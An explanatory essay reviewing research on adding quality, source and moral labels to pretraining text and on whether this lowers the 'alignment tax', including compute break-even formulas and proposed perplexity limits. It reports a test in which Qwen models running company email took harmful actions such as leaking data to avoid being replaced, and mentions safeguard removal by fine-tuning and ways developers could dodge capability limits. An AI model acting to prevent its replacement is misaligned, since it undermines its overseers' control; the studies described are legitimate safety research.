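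A prefix can have a large effect even when it doesn't rate the text. Gao and colleagues tested the model they had trained with web addresses on four benchmarks, without giving it solved examples. Its average score was 54.0 with no address in the prompt, 52.3 with the address of the message board 4chan, and 57.4 with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster. The 5.1-point difference between the two addresses is about five times the gain from training with addresses in the main experiment.

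Synthetic text is the most likely cause of the small benefit that Sam and colleagues saw from early safety data. An 8-billion-parameter model rephrased the pages used to train 1.7-billion-parameter models, so it may also have passed on some of its skill. Training on an equal amount of harmless text rephrased by the same model would show whether the safety content mattered. Synthetic text is less likely to explain a large gain from moral comments, which made up only 0.55% of the training tokens in the experiments by Minder and colleagues. Even if each of those tokens had the effect of ten ordinary ones, the comments would equal about 5.5% more training.

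The only evidence on a weaker labeller comes from chess. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a model trained on games with written descriptions to play in a style requested in words. A large language model wrote some of the descriptions, and a student model trained on its output wrote others. The paper measures how informative the descriptions are by comparing the loss on a game given the right description with the loss given a wrong one.

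By this measure, the student's descriptions were as informative as its teacher's, although less varied. In a sample of a million label sets, only 58% of the student's short labels were distinct, compared with 86% of the teacher's. Removing contradictory labels from the student's training data kept it from copying the teacher's 4.5% rate of contradictions. A cheaper labeller may therefore be good enough for some tasks. However, a wrong description can mislead the model, so the measure overstates how much a right description helps compared with none. It also doesn't show how well a model trained with labels plays without them.

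### Why do coarse grades help in one study and not in another?

Fan and colleagues found no benefit from placing a coarse quality score before each document, but Cui and colleagues reported a gain of 6.3 points from five grades. Most of this apparent conflict disappears when both models are tested without a grade.

| | Fan and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled text | Educational web pages with scores of 3 to 5 | Mathematics and code with all five grades |
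| Judge | Linear model trained on a language model's scores | Language model using five criteria |
| Benchmarks | Nine, none in mathematics or programming | Eight, including four in mathematics and programming |
| Change without a grade at test time | −0.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Change with the best grade at test time | Not part of the main comparison | +6.3 points |

The difference depends on the prefix as well as the choice of benchmarks. Without a prefix, Cui and colleagues' labelled model averaged 0.3 points below the ordinary one in mathematics and programming. With the "medium-high" prefix, it was 11.1 points ahead. On the four other benchmarks, the same prefix gave a gain of only about 1.4 points.

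Both studies use MMLU and ARC-Challenge. In Fan and colleagues' study, coarse scores left the MMLU result unchanged and lowered the ARC-Challenge result by 1.2 points. In Cui and colleagues' study, grades raised MMLU by 0.3 points and ARC-Challenge by 0.6 without a prefix, and raised both by 1.9 points with the prefix "medium-high".

The effect of a prefix probably depends on the type of task. In the mathematics and programming tests, the model writes a long answer, so a prefix can change its style, length and care at every step. Most of the tests that Fan and colleagues used ask the model to choose between short answers, which leaves less room for such changes. Their text had also passed a quality filter, so its scores covered a narrower range.

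Fan and colleagues could check this explanation without any new training by putting the highest score before each test question.

Test-time prefixes can't explain why fine quality scores did better than coarse ones, because Fan and colleagues tested both models with an empty label. The scores also carry too little information to explain it. A score with 26 values could reduce an ideal predictor's loss by at most 3.3 nats per document, and a score with three values by at most 1.1, both tiny fractions of the total loss. Finer groups may help a model learn, but the evidence is thin. Fine scores raised the average by 0.6 points, while placing the same five meaningless tokens before most documents raised it by 0.4, even though this didn't sort the documents into useful groups.

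### The missing controls for alignment labels

No published study appears to have shuffled alignment labels between pretraining documents, or replaced them with random strings, and then measured general ability. In the closest experiment, Minder and colleagues changed the content of their comments in a set of smaller runs. Models trained on plain summaries scored close to the ordinary model on the constitution questions, so adding text about each document was not enough to produce the alignment gain.

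Moral comments in the third person also left the score close to the ordinary model's. The gain therefore seems to require moral content in the assistant's own voice, which fits the idea that post-training connects the assistant to a persona from pretraining. These runs tested how well the models followed the constitution, resisted jailbreaks and handled moral dilemmas, so they don't show whether moral comments teach general abilities faster than summaries do.

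*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) shows how to build stricter controls, although it concerns post-training. In its main run, a model learns from a teacher's choice between two words for each prompt. The control runs change only these choices and keep the prompts, their order, the vocabulary and the amount of training the same. One control shuffles the teacher's choices. Another removes the teacher altogether and uses a public model's choices instead. The strictest control keeps the same overall set of answers and matches them for difficulty, but makes half of them differ from the teacher's.

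A developer could adapt all three to harm tags:

1. Shuffle the tags across the whole training set. With 4.7% of documents tagged as harmful, about 91% would keep the same tag by chance, but only about one harmful document in 20 would still have a harm tag.
2. Shuffle the tags only among documents from the same website with similar lengths and similar losses under an ordinary model. If the real tags still worked better, the gain could not come just from what they reveal about source or difficulty.
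3. Replace the judge's tags with those of a small model that has had no safety training. If these worked equally well, the judge's skill would not be the cause.

For written comments, a developer could vary which model writes them. Before choosing a writer, Minder and colleagues had four language models comment on the same 5,000 documents, and a fifth model judged the comments. It accepted 95% of the comments from the best writer and 89% of those from the worst. On documents with a harm rating of 4, the gap was wider, at about 91% to 77%. Training a separate model on each writer's comments would show whether better moral reasoning in the comments also improves general ability, provided the comments had similar lengths and covered the same documents.

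## When would labelling lower the alignment tax?

Even if such controls showed that moral labels speed up pretraining, the developer would still have to pay for the labels. Labelling with a small judge model can recover its cost by saving as little as 2–12% of the training tokens, but with a large judge it may have to save more than half of them. The saving is also relative to some other model the developer could have trained, so whether the alignment tax is negative depends on which model is chosen for comparison.

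### From lost time to lost ability

The idea of an alignment tax began as a claim about time. In *aligning adds time* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One takes every shortcut, while the other hurries where it can but keeps at least a 25% chance of producing an aligned AI. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project took three years, the careful one would take at least four and a half, and if the careless one took ten, the careful one would take at least twelve.

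He reasoned from ordinary engineering, where a careful team tests more, builds extra parts for monitoring and rejects fast solutions that it can't inspect. He gave the example of NASA, which wrote almost error-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line.

The earliest use cited in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* is from a talk Paul Christiano gave in August 2019. Christiano credited Yudkowsky with the idea but described a gap in ability between an AI that is "robustly trying to do what I want" and one that is "competent or intelligent".

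Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, later divided the alignment tax into lower performance, development costs and delays before release in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. For labelled pretraining, dividing the tax by when the developer incurs each part is more useful.

| Part of the tax | What it includes | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Running the judge model | Once per set of labels |
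| Training | Extra tokens, and safety training after pretraining | Once per model |
| Lost performance | Worse results, or the compute needed to make up for them | Whenever someone uses the model for an affected task |
| Running costs | Prefixes, verdicts within answers, discarded drafts | With every answer |

A speed-up lowers only the training part, so the other three can cancel it.

Leike proposed converting lost performance into compute. If an aligned model always needs two attempts to match an unaligned model's single attempt, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, compute rises by 30%. (Leike's figure for this case is 40%, but that includes the first attempt, which the unaligned model would make too.)

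### What researchers have measured

Most measurements of the tax concern methods that developers apply after pretraining. The early ones suggested that larger models pay less.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested prompting, one of the simplest methods, on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt, placed before the user's input, consisted of 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant, 4,600 words in total. It typically made small models worse at language or programming tests but made little difference to large ones. It also required more computation each time the model was used, because the model had to process the conversations as well as the question. Askell and colleagues could avoid this extra computation by training the model to make the same predictions without the prompt.

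OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is rewarded for giving the kind they prefer. The first version did worse than the original GPT-3 on some tests of question answering and translation. Mixing pretraining text into the RLHF training removed most of the decline. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller share of the budget for a larger model.

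*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that the alignment tax depended on model size. After RLHF, small models did worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no solved examples, and as well as before when it did. Bai and colleagues called these gains "alignment bonuses" and warned that experiments on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

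That warning matters for alignment labels because the main experiments with safety tags and moral comments used models with at most 3 billion parameters. A small loss at that size might disappear in a larger model. However, RLHF is applied after pretraining, so findings about RLHF may not carry over to labels that are present during pretraining.

The concern returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues titled *Safety Tax: Safety Alignment Makes Your Large Reasoning Models Less Reasonable*.

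Some newer methods appear to avoid most of this loss. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) trains a reasoning model to prefer safe reasoning as well as safe answers. Without one component of the method, unsafe reasoning fell from 77.3% to 8.0% and unsafe answers from 53.4% to 1.3%. Adding that component made the model safer still while preserving its general reasoning performance. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the trade-off depends on how researchers train and test a model, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

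*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed earlier studies and found that the tax generally shrank as models in the same family got larger, although most comparisons covered only two to five sizes. Canale also reanalysed public data on text classifiers trained to resist attacks. The compute needed to keep attack success below 10% grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much compute for its defence, which is a smaller share of its training budget. This result does not cover how much ability a model loses when it is made safe.

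Canale proposes measuring lost ability by bringing each model to the same level of safety and then converting any drop in capability into the equivalent training compute. This unit suits labels because it puts lower scores and faster training on one scale. In the main experiment by Gao and colleagues, an ordinary model needed 50% more training to gain one benchmark point. At that stage of training, a label that lowered the model's score by even one point could cancel a large saving in tokens.

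### The break-even point

Training on T tokens takes about 6NT operations, and a judge with N′ parameters takes about 2N′T′ to process T′ tokens. Annotation therefore adds this fraction to the training compute:

a = 2N′T′ / 6NT = N′T′ / 3NT

Suppose an ordinary model would need kT tokens to match a labelled model trained on T. The ordinary run costs 6NTk and the labelled one costs 6NT(1 + a), so labelling saves compute when

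k > 1 + a.

The share of tokens saved is 1 − 1/k, which has to exceed a / (1 + a).

Training a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a scale close to that of the main runs by Cui and colleagues, takes 4.5 × 10²¹ operations. A judge that uses 3 billion parameters for each token would take 6 × 10²⁰ operations to process the whole training set, which would add about 13% to the training compute.

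| Judge | Share of text labelled | Compute added | Token saving needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion active parameters | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 billion active parameters | 100% | 13% | 12% |
| 30 billion parameters, all active | 15% | 20% | 17% |
| 30 billion parameters, all active | 100% | 133% | 57% |

Cui and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. It has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them, the active parameters, for each token. Their formula includes the judge's "size", so the estimated compute is ten times higher if a developer enters the total parameters instead of the active ones. The active parameters give the better estimate because the judge doesn't use the others to process that token.

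T′ includes the tokens that the judge writes. Cui and colleagues have the judge reason about each document and then explain every score. If the answer doesn't follow the required format, they ask again up to three times. A judge that wrote one token for every two it read would raise the 13% in the table to 20%.

**Reuse.** The developer pays for annotation once, even if the model goes through the text several times or several models train on it. Let f be the share of text labelled, w the number of tokens the judge writes for each token it reads, E the number of passes through the text and R the number of training runs of the same size. Then

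a = f(1 + w)N′ / 3NER.

With the 30-billion-parameter judge, full labelling and w = 0.5, annotation adds 200% to the compute for a single training run with one pass over the data. If ten runs share the same labels, annotation adds 20% to each. It also adds 20% to a single run if the model is ten times larger and trained on the same text.

Reuse has limits, though. Cui and colleagues suspect that some labels become less informative as the model improves, and suggest that a developer might update them during training. Each update would add to the annotation cost.

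A developer could also label only the text used at the end of training. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI, which lowered benchmark scores by at most 4 points. They got most of the alignment benefit when they added the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training. If moral comments worked the same way, a developer could annotate only a tenth of the text, but any training speedup from the labels would be limited to that last tenth.

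**Operations and processor time.** The formula can greatly underestimate the real cost. If the documents that Minder and colleagues annotated had the corpus average of about 1,000 tokens, then by the formula, writing the moral comments should have taken about 0.4 times as much compute as pretraining the larger model, even if all 35 billion parameters of the model that wrote them were active. It actually took twice as many processor hours as that pretraining. One likely reason is that a model writes one token at a time, which uses processors less efficiently than training does. The model writing the comments also had to process the constitution, which the estimate leaves out.

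Running a model takes 2N operations per token, so after 3T tokens it has used as much compute as training did. If a safety method made every answer take 5% more compute, the extra would reach a sixth of the training compute after 10T tokens, and a popular model can process far more than that. A short prefix adds little compute, but a method that discards half its drafts could add more than any plausible speed-up saves.

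Quality grades can pass the break-even test if the developer uses a prefix. Cui and colleagues reported savings of up to 2.8 times with this method, even after counting annotation. No alignment label has yet clearly brought k above 1. Until one does, the full cost of annotation adds to the tax unless the labels reduce the need for other safety work.

### The argument for a negative tax

In September 2024, *The case for a negative alignment tax* challenged the view, found in LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry, that a tax of zero is the best possible outcome. Its argument has four premises:

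1. Companies will continue to build more capable AI, whatever alignment researchers prefer.
2. Some alignment methods also make a system more capable.
3. If a method produces both benefits together, even a developer who cares only about capability has a reason to adopt it.
4. Researchers can probably find better methods of this kind, perhaps by building systems that take other people's interests into account when they plan.

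The essay concludes that researchers should look for such methods. It accepts that developers would still face some trade-offs between safety and performance, but argues that a good method could improve both compared with current systems.

The main evidence for the second premise is RLHF, which made GPT-4 safer and far more useful than its base model. Leike also reports that people, on average, preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt.

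But Bai and colleagues point out that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training. Its advantage came from learning to be helpful, which supports the reply that a purely helpful system would be cheaper still. The reader who made this reply also gave the example of an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of a plan before acting. Checking whether the plan will work makes the agent more capable, but the additional check of whether it is ethical takes slightly longer and so adds a small positive tax.

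The essay answers that some techniques can serve either purpose, while others inherently improve both alignment and capability, and it puts RLHF in the second group. The results of Bai and colleagues make this doubtful. They trained models to predict which answers people would prefer, and those trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger models trained on both kinds of data could judge both, so the two goals are compatible, but a developer can train for one without the other.

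### Why zero can be the floor

The reply can be put as a simple inequality. For a given level of capability, define the tax as

tax = cost of the cheapest aligned system − cost of the cheapest system of any kind.

The cheapest system overall can't cost more than the cheapest aligned system, because every aligned system is also a system. The tax is therefore zero if the cheapest system is aligned, and positive otherwise. Yudkowsky's comparison has a similar effect because it assumes both projects have the same ideas. If moral labels made training cheaper, the careless project could use them too.

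The tax can be negative only if the aligned system is compared with the cheapest *unaligned* system. Suppose moral labels lower the cost of a capable model from 100 to 90 and also make it aligned. If the cheapest unaligned model still costs 100, the tax is −10.

That gap may not last, because a developer who wanted an unaligned model could train with the labels and then remove the alignment. If removal costs r, the unaligned model costs at most 90 + r, so the tax can't be lower than −r. Removal can be very cheap for some kinds of safety training. Canale's review cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. A large negative tax in this sense therefore requires both labels that speed up learning and alignment that is expensive to remove.

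Recent papers on safety training also differ on whether the alignment tax can be negative. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the base model, and counts any improvement as a tax of zero. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the score after safety training from the score before it, and allows a negative result. If a model's score rises from 70 to 72, the tax is 0 by the first definition and −2 by the second.

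### Choosing the model to compare with

In practice, a developer compares a few available recipes. The next table gives invented compute requirements for four of them, as percentages of the compute for ordinary pretraining. All four models are equally capable, and the two with safety training are also equally safe.

| Recipe | Annotation | Pretraining | Safety training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
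| No labels, no safety training | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No labels, full safety training | 0 | 100 | 8 | 108 |
| Quality labels, no safety training | 2 | 85 | 0 | 87 |
| Moral labels, lighter safety training | 2 | 90 | 3 | 95 |

The model with moral labels costs 5 less than the ordinary unaligned model, which makes the tax negative, but 8 more than the model with quality labels and no safety training, which makes it positive. The sign depends on the choice of baseline, since the moral labels are equally good in both comparisons.

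A company that intends to release a safe model anyway should compare the two recipes with safety training. Moral labels lower its tax from 8 to −5, measured against the ordinary unaligned model. Even if the labels didn't speed up pretraining, they would still be worth using. The tax would remain positive but fall from 8 to 5, because annotation and lighter safety training together cost less than full safety training.

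To find out whether the moral content itself lowers the cost of training, researchers need to use the model with quality labels as the baseline. They should also test a model with both kinds of label, because the savings might add up. If adding moral labels to the quality labels costs 2 units more in annotation and saves only 1 unit in pretraining, the moral labels raise the alignment tax, even if the combined recipe is much cheaper than ordinary training.

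Web addresses may be the hardest baseline to beat, because they need no judge model and have saved training tokens in several experiments. Adding a second label may not save any more, as Fan and colleagues found when they combined addresses with quality scores.

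## How would a speed-up change developers' incentives?

If moral labels did save more compute than web addresses or quality grades, even a developer with no interest in safety would have a reason to use them. *Turning compute into intelligence*, Air Street Press' interview with an Anthropic researcher, has a section headed "Safety is a capability, not a tax on it", which expresses a similar hope. But saving compute would not by itself make models safer. Developers would also have to keep the moral part of the labels and train their models so that this part affects the models' behavior.

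### From cheaper training to safer models

The hopeful argument has four steps:

1. Moral labels lower the cost of training a capable model.
2. Developers adopt them to save money, without any law that requires it.
3. More models therefore learn from text with moral judgements attached.
4. Those models behave better when people use them.

No experiment has yet shown that moral labels lower the cost of training, and any saving would have to exceed the cost of annotation. It is easier to believe that developers would adopt moral labels if research showed a saving, since earlier research led StepFun to use source labels in a very large training run.

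Widespread moral labels might not teach good values, because a label reflects the values of whoever chose the judge model and wrote its instructions. One developer's judge might mark an article on contraception as harmful while another's marks it as harmless. Both sets of labels could sort the training text equally well, so a saving in compute gives a developer no reason to prefer one set of values to the other.

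A developer that added moral comments to pretraining data only to save compute could miss most of the alignment benefit. When Minder and colleagues combined moral comments in pretraining with ordinary answers in post-training, the model lost most of its advantage on moral dilemmas. A developer interested only in saving compute would have little reason to rewrite its post-training data to match the comments.

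A model that has learned what a "harmful" tag means could also write more harmful text when given that tag, just as Luo and colleagues' model gave worse answers when the prompt asked for answers that would earn criticism. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can put the tag in front of a request.

### Keeping the saving and dropping the morals

The labels with the largest reported saving have no moral content. Cui and colleagues used a judge that scored only quality, so a developer can copy their method without making any moral judgements.

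Even if moral comments sped up training, a developer might be able to remove the moral part without losing the speed-up. A good comment on the landlord's post would explain what the tenant doesn't know and what they stand to lose, which could help a model predict other text. The sentence "I would not charge someone for damage they did not cause" adds the assistant's values, and a developer could delete it and keep the rest.

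Adding a moral judgement to a quality judgement takes little extra compute. Suppose a judge reads a 1,000-token document and writes 500 tokens of reasoning and quality scores. A moral score with a 50-token explanation raises the total from 1,500 tokens to 1,550, or about 3%. If annotation uses 20% as much compute as training, the moral score requires extra compute equal to about 0.7% of the training compute. A developer could justify that with a small benefit elsewhere, such as a shorter period of safety training.

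This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a developer that cares only about capability still has no reason to accept the 0.7%. Extra labels can also interfere with useful ones, as coarse quality scores did with web addresses.

### Faster progress for careless developers

A cheaper way to train capable models helps every developer, including those that take few precautions. Cui and colleagues acknowledge in their paper's impact statement that greater efficiency could give more people access to capable models, but also "lowers the barrier to entry to train such models with limited oversight". Their largest reported saving would cut the cost of a $28 million training run to $10 million.

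Large developers might not spend any less. They could keep the same budget and train a more capable model. Suppose a developer's training compute would otherwise triple every year. A label that saves a third of the tokens makes each unit of compute worth 1.5 times as much, which brings every later model forward by

log 1.5 / log 3 ≈ 0.37 years,

or a little over four months. A 2.8-fold saving would bring them forward by about 11 months.

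Supporters of a negative alignment tax reply that companies will keep building more capable AI anyway. If developers would soon have found an equal saving by other means, moral labels would change how they train their models but would hardly affect how fast AI advances. The reply is weaker if the labels add to those other savings, because the labels would then speed up AI progress.

Another reply uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of differential technological development. It holds that people should try to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, since the order in which they arrive can matter more than the overall speed. Suppose moral labels bring a dangerously capable model forward by four months and a reliable way to align it forward by ten. The period when the model exists without that method becomes six months shorter, so the labels help on balance. If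 they bring the method forward by only one month, the period becomes three months longer.

This calculation leaves out laws, computer security and safety research that labels don't help, all of which people would have four months less to develop. The calculation also assumes that developers use the labels as intended. A developer that removed the moral part of the labels would still progress four months faster, but without the alignment benefit.

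### Telling safety from capability

Critics use the word *safetywashing* for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. This can happen by accident, because more capable models also score higher on many safety benchmarks.

Researchers can check a safety benchmark for this problem by comparing it with a capability score. To compute that score, they collect many models' results on a range of ability tests and find the weighted combination that explains most of the variation between models. If the benchmark correlates closely with the capability score, it mostly measures capability, and developers can raise their results just by training larger models.

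A fair test of moral labels would adjust for capability. Suppose ordinary models gain 2 points on an ethics test for every point they gain in capability. A labelled model with 3 more points of capability should then score 6 points higher on ethics, even if the moral content had no effect. If it scored 14 points higher, the other 8 points could be due to the moral content.

The comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* do well by this standard. They made the model follow the constitution more often while general benchmark scores stayed about the same, so greater capability probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the comments brought no clear speed-up, and the first premise of the hopeful argument is that there is one.

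Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika have warned about safety research that improves capabilities as a side effect. Supporters of a negative alignment tax see the same side effect as the reason developers will adopt the research. Which view is right depends on what developers would do otherwise. The capability gain may persuade a developer that would have skipped alignment work to do some, but if the developer would have done the work anyway, the gain only speeds up AI.

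### Why developers adopt alignment training now

Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have tested alignment training before post-training, for a reason other than making models more capable. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model specification, which sets out how a model should behave and why. They then trained the models on example conversations as usual.

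The extra stage is there because a model can learn the wrong lesson from examples alone. In one experiment, two copies of a Llama model first trained on documents explaining the same preferences in cheese. The first copy's documents explained them as a preference for affordable products, and the second's as a preference for American ones. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred affordable options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

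A more realistic test put the model in charge of a company's email. The model found that the company might replace it, and it could take harmful actions, such as leaking data, to prevent this. The table shows how often two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models acted harmfully.

| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
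| Documents about the specification, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations to reach a similar level of safety. The advantage shrank when Qwen3 trained on many examples with reasoning.

The speed-up saves only on safety training, so it lowers a positive alignment tax for a developer that wants a safe model but doesn't benefit one that would have skipped safety training.

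Anthropic also trains Claude on documents, including fiction, in which an AI assistant does the right thing in difficult moral situations. It adopted this approach because the good behaviour carried over to new situations.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Careful developers therefore don't need a speed-up to invest in alignment. A speed-up would matter most to developers that would otherwise invest little in it, but they are also the most likely to drop the moral part of the labels.

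### Limits measured by perplexity

Shared safety standards could also influence developers' choices. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform such standards. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

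The news site overfeed.news lists some of OpenAI's figures in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits would rise over time, and Downes (2026), in a commentary, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

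Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

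| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Across 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, capability rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models of this kind. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once a limit gave developers a reason to put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

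### How labels could escape such a limit

Reinforcement learning is the main way to make a model more capable without lowering its pretraining loss, but labels could be another. In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, labelling documents with web addresses raised benchmark scores without improving perplexity. Suppose a regulator had set a minimum perplexity of 13.0. The ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens and the labelled model trained on 160 billion both averaged 56.7 on the benchmarks, but only the ordinary model would have broken the limit, because its perplexity was 12.9 and the labelled model's was 13.3.

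A perplexity test on ordinary text could also fail to detect the benefit of quality grades. Cui and colleagues' main model was much better at mathematics and programming only when the prompt included a grade, and ordinary text has no such prefix.

A label that improved a model's general understanding of text would lower perplexity as well as the cost of training. The developer would reach the perplexity limit sooner and at lower cost, but would still have to stop there. The limit would therefore favour labels that improve only benchmark scores over labels that improve the model's understanding of text.

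Developers could also raise perplexity on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some real text, but it could still be very capable. A developer using labels could do something subtler by postponing the cooldown until after the test, if the model predicted unlabelled text worse before the cooldown.

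Other limits would have different weaknesses. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman prefers a cap on compute. A label that saved a third of the training tokens would let a developer train a more capable model under the same cap, particularly if the cap did not count the compute used for annotation. Kaplan suggests measuring the capability of finished models, along with their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. A capability test would detect the gain from quality grades if the testers used the best prefix.

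Developers could use a pause at the limit to annotate their training text, so that the labels are ready for the next run. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's concern that developers could spend the time finding better ways to train.

Limits might encourage developers to use moral labels even if the labels saved no compute. Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, a developer would need to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going further. If moral labels made good behaviour more reliable, and the required tests could detect the difference, a developer that kept the labels could pass the threshold sooner than one that dropped them.
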